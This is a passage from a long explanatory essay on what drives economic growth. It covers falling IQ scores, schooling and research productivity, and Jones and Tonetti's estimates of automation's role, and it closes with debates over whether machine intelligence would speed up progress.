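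Birth order complicates the comparison because later-born children usually score somewhat lower than their older siblings. Missing scores are another difficulty. Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that more scores were missing in the later years, often for men whose brothers had low scores. After allowing for both problems, Bratsberg and Rogeberg found almost the same trends within families as between them. For men born up to 1975, scores rose by 0.20 points a year among brothers and 0.18 across families. For men born later, scores fell by 0.33 points a year among brothers and 0.34 across families.

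This is strong evidence against a genetic explanation, and also against immigration changing the mix of families, since the sample included only men born in Norway to Norwegian-born parents. Bratsberg and Rogeberg mention schooling, media, nutrition and health as possible causes, but the evidence does not identify the cause.

A comparison of brothers also cannot separate a change in ability from a change in the test, because brothers take it in different years. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026) note in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* that the Norwegian forces switched the arithmetic test to multiple choice in the 1990s, around the time scores began to fall. The switch would more likely have raised scores than lowered them, but it shows that even this unusually stable test has changed.

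Scores have also fallen outside Norway. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries. In Germany, *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that students' scores on pattern puzzles fell by about 5 points in a decade, on a test that passed checks for comparability across years. In the United States, Flynn and Michael Shayer reported steady gains up to 2014, but other researchers have found slowing gains or falling scores.

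### Scores and growth at different dates

The gains in test scores came at the wrong time to explain the start of industrial growth, whatever the tests measure. If scores had risen by 0.28 points a year since 1780, the average Briton of 1780 would have had an IQ of about 35 by the standard of 2013. People with that score today need help with everyday life, and the people who built and ran the first cotton mills plainly did not need such help. Either the gains began much later than industrial growth, or they are not gains in general ability.

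Rising ability might still have helped later on, but American growth began to slow in the 1970s while fluid scores were rising by 0.43 points a year, faster than in the 1940s. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) reports that output per person grew by 1.76 per cent a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.50 per cent from 1950 to 1973, and 1.82 per cent from 1973 to 1995.

Scores match growth no better when the comparison is with growth some twenty years later, when the people who took the tests had reached their most inventive years. The slow gains of 1938–52 would then line up with the boom that ended in 1973, and the faster gains of 1952–85 with the weaker growth that followed. These comparisons are rough, since the scores come from many countries and the growth rates from one. Growth might also have slowed even more without the rise in scores, but these dates show no close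 link between the two.

### Schooling and research in the growth accounts

Ordinary growth accounting leaves ideas in the remainder, total factor productivity. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Charles Jones proposed a way to break that remainder down. In his model, new ideas come from researchers, and the number of researchers depends on the population and on the share of workers who do research. Unlike a tractor, an idea such as a better way of ploughing can help every farmer at once, so the total number of ideas matters rather than the number per person.

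Jones attributed about 30 per cent of the growth in American output per hour between 1950 and 1993 to schooling, about half to the rising share of workers in research, and most of the rest to population growth. Fernald and Jones repeated the calculation for 1950 to 2007, when output per hour grew by about 2 per cent a year.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
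| Schooling and other worker characteristics | 0.4 | 20% |
| Rising share of workers in research | 1.2 | 58% |
| Growing population | 0.4 | 21% |

Schooling's share is smaller here mainly because Fernald and Jones measured human capital differently. The research figures are for the advanced countries combined because Americans also used ideas from abroad.

In these accounts, adding researchers mattered far more than making each worker more skilled. However, the method assumes much of this result. Fernald and Jones found that the number of researchers grew by 4.2 per cent a year and the stock of ideas by 1.6 per cent. They divided the second figure by the first and concluded that a 1 per cent increase in researchers adds 0.38 per cent to the stock of ideas. This calculation attributes the whole remainder to researchers, including anything that production workers discovered or that people gained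 by reasoning better.

The schooling estimate has firmer support, because economists can compare the wages of people with more and less education. Average schooling among American adults rose by about a year per decade. If each year raises a worker's output by 6 per cent, this adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, somewhat more than the broader measure in the table. But schooling rose much more slowly for people born after 1950, and had stopped rising among the youngest adults in the data. Fernald and Jones point out that the share of workers in research cannot grow forever either, and that only population could keep contributing indefinitely.

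### Test scores and national growth

Years of schooling are a poor measure of how much pupils learn. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared 50 countries using pupils' scores in international maths and science tests. Between 1960 and 2000, countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, after allowing for initial income and years of schooling. Over forty years, that would make a country more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been. After allowing for test scores, years of schooling explained almost none of the remaining differences in growth.

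Hanushek and Woessmann also looked at how scores varied within countries. Growth was 0.3 percentage points faster where the share of pupils with basic skills was 10 points higher, and 1.3 points faster where the share of top performers was 10 points higher. This seems to support the importance of the upper tail, but top performers made up only about 5 per cent of pupils in a typical country, so an increase of 10 points would triple their number.

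One objection is that growth could have raised test scores. Many of the tests took place during or after the growth that the scores are supposed to explain, and a country that becomes rich can pay for better schools and raise healthier children. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, have high scores, but they also had decades of rapid growth in which to improve their schools.

Hanushek and Woessmann reply that countries that spend more on schools do not generally score much higher, and that early test scores predict later economic growth. They also found that immigrants to the United States who were educated in high-scoring countries earned more than those educated in low-scoring ones. There was no such difference among immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools, which suggests that schools rather than family culture produced the difference in skills.

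The immigrant comparison concerns wages, and a skill that raises one person's wage need not make a whole country grow faster. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye also argued in 2017 that the link between test scores and growth is much weaker when growth is measured in the years after the tests. Leaving out East Asia also weakens the link by about a third.

Even if the link is causal, it is mostly evidence about adopting existing technology. Countries such as South Korea grew quickly by taking up machines and methods that others had already developed, much as nineteenth-century France hired English mechanics. The tests measure what pupils have learned in maths and science, which is closer to human capital than to cognitive ability.

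### Who becomes an inventor

Studies of individuals come closer to testing the role of ability. In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen matched Finnish patent records to men's scores on a test taken before military service. Wahlkrantz and Melin describe it as a 37-minute test of verbal, arithmetical and spatial reasoning.

Men with higher test scores were more likely to become inventors. This was partly because they stayed in school longer, but scores still mattered among men with similar education. Scores mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or a lawyer. The pattern also held between brothers close in age who had grown up in the same home, so family background alone does not explain it.

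This is good evidence that ability helps individuals invent, but it does not show that invention increased because people became more able. If a country has a fixed number of research jobs, the people with the highest scores may get them in every generation, whatever the average score.

Opportunity also matters a great deal. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked 1.2 million American inventors to tax records in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). Children of the richest 1 per cent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. The researchers used maths scores from New York City school records to test whether ability explained the gap. Differences in scores at about the age of eight accounted for less than a third of it. Children near the top of their class in maths were much more likely to become inventors if their parents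 were well off.

Bell and colleagues think contact with inventors explains much of the rest. Children who grew up in an area with many inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent in it. Girls were more likely to do so if the local inventors included women, while male inventors had no effect on them. General ability or good schools could hardly explain such a specific pattern. Bell and colleagues calculate that America would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from less wealthy families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families.

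That is an upper estimate of the gain, since the number of patents would probably not quadruple. Some of the extra inventors would compete to solve the same problems, and some would leave other useful work.

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed about 4,700 people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics publications later in life and 4.5 per cent more citations. Someone who scored ten points higher published about 29 per cent more on average. Differences in ability, or at least in ability combined with early training, still mattered among people who were all exceptional.

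But competitors from poor countries published 34 per cent less than those from rich countries with the same score, and other mathematicians cited their work 56 per cent less. Many never became mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the group would have published about 10 per cent more if everyone had published as much as equally able competitors from rich countries. Mathematics papers are not a direct measure of technological progress, and teenagers who went into engineering or business may have contributed more to it there.

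In these studies, ability helps determine who invents, but the results also suggest that countries waste much of the ability they have. A country could therefore get more inventors without anyone becoming cleverer.

### Inventions made more than once

Different people have often made the same invention, which suggests that progress did not depend on a few irreplaceable people. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the patent office on the same day.

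Ogburn and Thomas accepted that invention takes ability, but they argued that inherited ability changes little from one century to the next, so every large population has people able to make the next invention. When that invention appears depends on whether the necessary knowledge and tools exist. A brilliant Roman could not have invented the telephone without batteries and wire, but by 1876 several people could.

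The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that many of the inventions on the list of simultaneous inventions were not really the same, and that the inventors had sometimes heard of each other's work. The list also omits inventions that only one person made, so it cannot show how common simultaneous invention is.

Even a long list of multiple discoveries would not show that inventions are inevitable. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported 264 cases of multiple discovery, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. If successful discoverers were distributed at random among possible discoveries, an average of 0.85 per discovery would produce about the same ratio of twos to threes. With that average, about 43 per cent of possible discoveries would have been missed at the time. The model is crude, but it shows that many simultaneous discoveries can occur alongside many missed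 ones.

Cases in which two or more people independently made the same discovery are better evidence that no individual was indispensable than that ability was unimportant. Without Newton, Leibniz would still have published calculus, but Leibniz was also exceptionally able. An invention would probably come sooner if the people working on the problem were abler or more numerous.

### Why steady progress takes more researchers

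The number of people working on problems has in fact grown enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked what each researcher achieved. They defined research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ number of researchers

If twice as many researchers produce the same growth rate, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues usually calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by what highly educated workers earned. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, so it counts spending on equipment as if it had gone to hiring researchers.

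Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's law. This is a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research effort needed to sustain it grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip, per year | 35% | 35% |
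| Researchers (illustrative) | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| Growth per researcher, in percentage points | 0.035 | 0.0019 |

Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8 per cent a year. At that rate it halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort in the same time to keep Moore's law going.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by around 5 per cent a year in work on crop yields and on deaths from cancer and heart disease, a decline that recalls the falling number of new drugs per dollar. It also fell at more than 85 per cent of the American firms in their sample. Across the whole American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while growth in total factor productivity had fallen by somewhat less than half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. According to Nintil, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund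 later used the same method and found declines in China and Germany.

Research productivity may have fallen because researchers find the easier ideas first. They may also have more to learn before they can contribute, which would explain why inventors now get their first patent later and work in larger teams. Rapid expansion could also lower average productivity. If a field grows eighteenfold, more people will duplicate one another's work, and some of the newcomers will be less suited to it. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips fell so quickly partly because the industry expanded its research so much.

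Test scores and schooling both rose for most of the twentieth century while each researcher's contribution to growth fell, which is hard to reconcile with the view that rising ability drove progress. Greater ability may have prevented an even steeper fall, but it did not come close to offsetting whatever was making progress harder.

This all depends on how one counts ideas. Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage improvements as equal numbers of ideas, so an increase from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as one from one billion to two billion. They acknowledge that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the writer finds it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and he sees no reason to expect the next doubling to be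 as easy as the first.

The result for chips reverses if we count the transistors added instead of the percentage growth. Doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million between 1971 and 2014. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each researcher added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as in 1971. Both measures are valid, but percentage growth is more useful for explaining growth in living standards, which economists also measure in percentages.

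For the whole economy, the choice of units matters less. If total factor productivity grew by about 1.6 per cent a year, it roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s. A given percentage gain was then three times as large in absolute terms, but the annual percentage gain had almost halved, so the absolute gain per year had less than doubled. Research effort had grown 23-fold, so even the absolute gain per researcher fell by a factor of about 13.

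The whole-economy figures have other weaknesses. Total factor productivity also changes when workers move to more productive firms, which has little to do with research. The measure of spending on ideas includes software, books, music and films but leaves out foreign research that Americans used. The chip figures have a similar problem, because companies also spent research money on making chips faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient. If a growing share of the money went to these other aims, the number of researchers working on density grew less than eighteenfold, and their productivity fell by less than estimated. Bloom and colleagues argue that reasonable corrections would not remove the decline, and an error large enough to explain the whole 41-fold fall seems unlikely.

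## How much American growth since 1950 came from automation

The number of researchers measures the effort that went into new ideas, but not where in production those ideas took effect. They could have improved machines, made people better at their work, or let machines take over work that people used to do. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti tried to separate these effects in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of their growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by 2023 would not have happened.

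This figure comes from the draft of 29 March 2026, which carries a warning that the numbers may change. The figure covers only TFP, so it leaves out growth from more equipment per worker or longer schooling.

### Tasks that people or machines can do

The paper builds on a 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which the economy is a set of tasks that capital gradually takes over from labour. Any tasks that stay with people hold back total output, but if machines take over every task in producing both goods and ideas, growth can become explosive. Neither machines nor people get better at any given task, and the rate of automation is determined outside the model.

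Jones and Tonetti let both improve, at different rates for different tasks. Either capital or labour can do each task:

output of a task = (machine productivity × capital used) + (labour productivity × labour used)

Capital here means equipment, software and buildings. A firm uses whichever is cheaper, so it automates a task when:

machine productivity ÷ rental cost of the machine ≥ labour productivity ÷ wage

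Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and makes 6 units in that time, so each unit costs $3.33. A machine that costs $40 an hour and makes 10 units is too expensive, at $4 a unit. Once engineers improve it to 12 units an hour, the cost per unit is the same for both and the firm is ready to switch.

Switching a task from a worker to a machine saves nothing at first, because the switch happens when the two cost the same. The gain comes as the machine improves. At 3.6 per cent a year, its cost per unit halves in about twenty years, while the worker might have become only slightly faster. If automation means only the moment of switching, one could therefore say that it contributed no growth. Jones and Tonetti compare asking how much growth came from automation to asking how much came from new firms. Apple contributed almost nothing in its first year and a great deal since, so the answer depends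 on how long it counts as new.

The model also combines tasks into total output, using an elasticity of substitution, σ, that measures how readily firms replace one task with another. If σ is 0.3 and one task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to the others, firms use only about 3 per cent more of it, so they spend less on it. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones are weak links that limit total output.

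Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 partly on the basis of studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of those studies found an average of 0.3, while two recent papers estimate between 0.4 and 0.7. In this model, such estimates should be higher than σ, because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise.

Spending on computers also supports a low value. Computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 per cent, although chips improved enormously throughout. If firms could easily have replaced everything else with computing, its share should have kept rising.

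### How Jones and Tonetti estimated the gap

The main equation divides TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − labour improvement)

One part of growth is the baseline, which is the rate at which people get better at the tasks they do, plus any gains that raise all output equally, such as moving resources to better firms. The other part is the extra gain on automated tasks from machines improving faster than people.

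Nobody records how fast people get better at individual tasks, so Jones and Tonetti inferred it from output per hour, which national statistics do record. Adjusted for labour's share of income, output per hour in American private business grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. Automation raises this figure even if no worker improves, because the same workforce can concentrate on fewer tasks. Jones and Tonetti needed an assumption and a measurement to work out how much of the 2.3 per cent came from this concentration.

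The assumption is that firms tend to automate costly tasks first, so a newly automated task had been using at least as much labour as the average task still done by people. The argument for this assumption rests on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to do easily what people find hard. Long calculations take people a long time but suit machines well, while walking and seeing come easily to people but were difficult to automate.

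The measurements come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which was asked to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people had been able to do in the past. In car making, these might include assembling engines and fitting windscreens. The tool then estimated what share of each task producers had automated at ten-year intervals. The average share for tasks in private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

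In the model, with σ at 0.3, dividing this rate by 0.7 gives the effect of concentrating labour on fewer tasks, which is 2.4 points a year. Subtracting that from 2.3 leaves a baseline of −0.1. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so the gap between machines and labour must have been about (1.2 + 0.1) ÷ 0.35, or 3.6 points with unrounded figures. This is a minimum because the assumption about costly tasks is worded as "at least as much labour".

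| Sector | Years | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead over labour, at least | TFP growth lost without further automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
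| Software | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The last column comes from a thought experiment in which firms automate no new tasks after the start, though machines and people improve as fast as they really did. At first, improvements in machines still deliver gains. But as the machines' work gets cheaper, firms spend a smaller share of their money on it, and further improvements matter less. By 2023 capital's share of income falls almost to zero, compared with the actual 42 per cent. Improvements in machines stayed important because firms kept automating new tasks.

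The percentages for individual industries are lower mainly because the experiment starts in 1987 for most of them, so the losses have less time to build up. For agriculture it starts in 1950, but agriculture had a high capital share and the smallest gap, so it loses less than private business as a whole.

### How firm the 87 per cent is

The estimate has already changed a great deal. In the draft of 15 January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and found that freezing automation would have cost 134 per cent of TFP growth, meaning that TFP would have fallen. In February the summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which accompanied a talk by the two economists, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The March draft gives these figures for private business:

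| Assumption | Machines' lead over labour, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (March baseline) | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 (January baseline) | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 points | – |

The fall from 134 to 87 per cent therefore comes from the new σ, not from better data on automation. The bottom row is more worrying, because the guaranteed lead of machines over people almost disappears if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two. The guaranteed loss from freezing automation would then be at most 42 per cent of 0.1 points, or about 3 per cent of TFP growth. The true loss could still be larger, but the method would no longer show it.

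Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this problem. They call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement" and joke in the January draft that it is the weak link in their results. They mention Google's Gemini as a check in their January slides, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate the margin of error. These checks would show how consistent the answers are, but chatbots trained on similar texts could consistently make the same mistake.

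Repeating the queries also doesn't settle what counts as one task. If people did 67 of 100 listed tasks in 1950 and still do 19, the automation rate is 1.7 per cent a year. A researcher who knew more about nursing than about factories might divide each of the 19 surviving human tasks into two. People would then have done 86 of 119 tasks in 1950 and 38 today, and the rate would be only 1.1 per cent. The guaranteed gap would fall from 3.6 points to about 1, though nothing in the economy had changed. The assumption that newly automated tasks used at least the average amount of labour has to hold for whichever list is used, and it is less plausible for some lists than others.

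That assumption could also fail because some jobs are both costly and hard to automate. Caring for children and old people, for example, takes a great deal of labour, and machines have taken over little of it. A few such cases would not matter, since the assumption concerns averages. Jones and Tonetti point out that later research can test it. Until then, the 87 per cent figure depends on the list of tasks, the assumption and σ all being about right.

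Another difficulty with the thought experiment is that firms would hardly have paid for decades of research into better computers if they could never put those computers to new uses. Some of that research might instead have gone into helping people do their own tasks better. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would have shifted, and they use the experiment to account for past growth, not to describe what would have happened.

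### Better machines and the people behind them

Even a perfect estimate would show only where the gains appeared, not what caused them. When BASF found a better ammonia catalyst, its equipment made more fertiliser from the same inputs. Growth accounts of this kind would record an improvement in capital whether the chemists had deduced the catalyst from theory or found it after thousands of tests. An exceptionally able engineer who designs a better machine also raises the productivity of capital, not labour.

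The low baseline is therefore weak evidence about mental ability. It covers how well people do the tasks they still do themselves, and official statisticians remove the effect of rising education before they calculate TFP. Jones and Tonetti guess that, apart from the effects of nutrition, a college graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer. That seems reasonable, but the comparison leaves out what graduates may have contributed by designing the computers.

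For the same reason, this result is consistent with Jones's earlier finding that growth in the number of researchers accounts for most of the rise in American output per hour, since this study is about what the researchers' ideas improved. It is also consistent with the much smaller share of nineteenth-century gains that Atack and colleagues credited to steam and water power, because they measured the effect of adding power to an operation, not decades of later improvement in every kind of equipment.

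### The weak-link formula

Making machines extremely good at a few things might not transform the economy, even though machines improve much faster than people. Jones and Tonetti show why by asking what would happen if one group of tasks had unlimited output and nothing else changed.

The calculation is simplest when σ is 0.5. Divide all tasks into groups A and B. The rule for combining them is then:

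1 ÷ total output = (a ÷ output of A) + (b ÷ output of B)

The constants a and b reflect each group's importance. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of total cost. Suppose A's share is *s*. If A's output becomes unlimited, a ÷ output of A shrinks to zero, leaving only the B term, which is 1 − *s* of the original sum. Total output is the reciprocal of the sum, so it rises to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its former level.

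For other values of σ below 1, the same steps give:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Cost share of tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer if σ is 0.5, and 1 per cent richer if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that half of all pay, or a third of GDP, goes to mental work that people could do remotely on a computer. Unlimited output of that work would then raise GDP by less than a fifth at their preferred σ. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors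 on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The table also shows that the result depends heavily on σ, especially when the share is large. Economists have estimated σ from decades in which machines took over a small part of the remaining work each year. No one knows whether the same estimate would apply if half the economy's tasks suddenly became free.

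The formula understates the gain, partly because it keeps the other inputs fixed, so the people whose work is automated do not move to other tasks. The earlier example of instant cotton spinning gave a gain of about 5 per cent because it let spinners move. If all the resources behind that third of GDP moved to the remaining tasks and were equally useful there, the inputs to those tasks would rise by half, and output would rise by nearly 80 per cent instead of 19. This is an upper estimate, because displaced workers would not immediately be as useful in new jobs, as when an accountant becomes an electrician.

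The formula also leaves out research. Unlimited mental work would presumably produce new ideas, some of which would improve the tasks that limit output. Jones and Tonetti add this effect when they consider the future.

### Simulating the next fifty years

In their simulations, automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research improves machines, which leads to more automation. The weak links slow this loop, as does the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which Bloom and colleagues measured. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate.

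Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios for AI. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labour. In the second, every machine in the economy improves 9.5 percentage points a year faster than labour, the lead machines had in the computer industry. Both scenarios assume that people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

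If the historical pattern continues, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060 Americans are 13 per cent richer than they would have been with steady growth. For about 75 years it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 per cent of them for ever. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep some tasks it falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve.

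If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent in 2020, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No economy can have an infinite income, so the model stops being usable at that date. The starting rate is also about twice the long-run American average, so the path is more useful as an extreme case than as a forecast.

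In slides from May 2026, Jones showed slightly faster growth in both versions, reaching 13 per cent in the faster one. He has described the two versions as extremes and thinks the real path probably lies between them.

Even the small acceleration projected on the historical pattern, from 2 to 2.5 per cent, depends partly on an assumption. To match past growth, Jones and Tonetti need a drag of 0.6 points a year that neither machines nor labour explain, perhaps from resources going to the wrong firms, and they assume it fades slowly to zero. Removing all of it would add 0.6 points to growth, more than the entire projected rise, so some of that rise may come from the fading drag and not from automation.

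The distant future is more fragile still. Whether growth explodes in the middle case, where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, depends on a measure of how strongly the loop reinforces itself:

strength of the loop ≈ (labour improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

Growth explodes if the strength is above 1, and otherwise settles at a constant rate equal to population growth × strength ÷ (1 − strength) if it is below 1. The full model gives a strength of 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the computer industry. With population growing by 1 per cent a year, a strength of 0.95 eventually produces growth of 19 per cent a year, but 0.9 would produce 9 per cent and 0.8 would produce 4 per cent. The January draft put the strength at 1.4, so growth exploded in its baseline, unlike in the March draft's. Yet the projected gain for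 2060 fell only from 19 to 13 per cent, because the slow start is much less sensitive to the estimates than the long-run outcome.

### Objections to the slow start

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies weak links as the main reason why economists expect so much less from AI than the people building it. One of the clearest objections comes from Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. It argues that Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from machines that each did one job, while what AI systems now learn on one task carries over to others. It expects that if robots can do general physical work by about 2030, there will no longer be many tasks that only humans can do to slow the economy, and energy and other physical limits will matter more.

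This is mainly a disagreement about how fast automation will go, and Bayesian Investor accepts that faster automation in the same model would produce much faster growth. The computer-industry version already shows part of this effect. But removing human weak links would still leave others, and if energy were the scarce input, the same formula would limit growth even with unlimited labour. Jones also points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. That shows how long the last difficult parts of a task can take, though it is a single case and developers mostly used much weaker AI.

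The historical data can't settle this disagreement. The figures for most industries end in 2017 and those for private business end in 2023, so they could hardly show a change in trend that began with recent AI systems. They are evidence of how automation has usually proceeded, which is a sensible starting point, but not of whether general-purpose systems will follow the same pattern.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) also combines slow automation with fast growth, but through a different mechanism. In its model, data improves machines at the tasks they already do and helps them take over new ones. Even if machines eventually take over every task, the share left to labour falls more and more slowly. For example, it might halve between the tenth year and the twentieth, then take another twenty years to halve again. Depending on the model's other assumptions, growth can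 still become explosive as capital accumulates, while wages stagnate in the long run.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that the economy always consists of the same tasks, so that ploughing with an ox and with a satellite-guided tractor both count as tilling the soil. This works well for farming but less well for goods that did not exist in 1950, though they say that a more complicated version with new products led to many of the same predictions. Buyers may also respond more strongly to a cheap product than a low σ implies, as foreign buyers of British cotton did. The formula can fail in this way more easily for an industry than for a whole economy, since the world as a whole has no foreign customers.

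Finally, GDP may miss some of the benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees that AI's effect on total growth will probably look small for years, but suggests that AI could help researchers progress faster against diseases such as cancer. A cure that added years to people's lives might raise GDP very little, even if people valued it more than anything else they could buy.

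## The arguments over whether machine intelligence would speed up progress

Jones and Tonetti treat AI as a continuation of earlier automation. But in the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good had argued that thinking machines would differ from all earlier machines because they could take over the work of improving machines.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make.

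His conclusion depends on how long each round of redesign would take, which he did not show. Suppose each round brings the same percentage improvement and the first takes a year. If every later round takes half as long as the last, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two years, so improvement becomes unlimited within two years. If every round takes a year, progress is fast but steady. If each takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the 25th takes almost ten years and the explosion gradually dies out.

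### Chimpanzees and people

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for evidence about this in human evolution. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar layout. Our ancestors separated from theirs only six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution. Yet only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. Natural selection did not become more effective over that time, and successive improvements did not take longer and longer. Yudkowsky concluded that modest improvements to a mind can enormously increase what it can do, and that there is no sign of these gains running out at the human level.

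Ege Erdil, who worked on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI, explained the same facts differently in *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any mental task a person can.) He thinks the main change was that people acquired language and culture. People can learn from what others have already worked out, while an animal has to learn almost everything from its own experience. Someone who grew up without speech, books or teachers would learn very slowly too. If Erdil is right, most of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from shared knowledge, and AI systems already have that advantage because developers train them on human writing.

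Patel replied that AI systems could make another jump of the same kind. A person takes years to pass on a skill, but a developer can copy everything one AI system has learned to thousands of others. Patel may well be right, but such a jump would come from better sharing rather than higher individual ability.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a single case in which brains, language, hands and social life all changed. It is good evidence that a fairly small biological change can have huge consequences, but it can't show how much of the gain came from raw reasoning, or whether another increase in reasoning would produce a similar gain.

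### Whether unchanged brains show that ability matters little

In 2022, the writer Magnus Vinding pointed out that "intelligence" can mean an individual's cognitive abilities or, more broadly, the ability to achieve goals. A society that can land a spacecraft on the Moon has a great deal of intelligence in the broader sense, but no individual in it could do so alone.

Vinding then described two models of progress. In one, individual cognitive ability is by far the main obstacle to growth, so the economy might double every few months or weeks once machines surpass people. In the other, which he prefers, ability is one of many obstacles, along with energy, materials, instruments and factories, so growth continues at roughly its past pace even when machines are better than people at most mental tasks.

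His main evidence is that human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, and some groups then may have had larger ones. Tools, culture and population changed enormously over the same period, and so did living standards. By 1950 new technology depended so heavily on existing technology that growth would have stopped at once without combustion engines or telecommunications.

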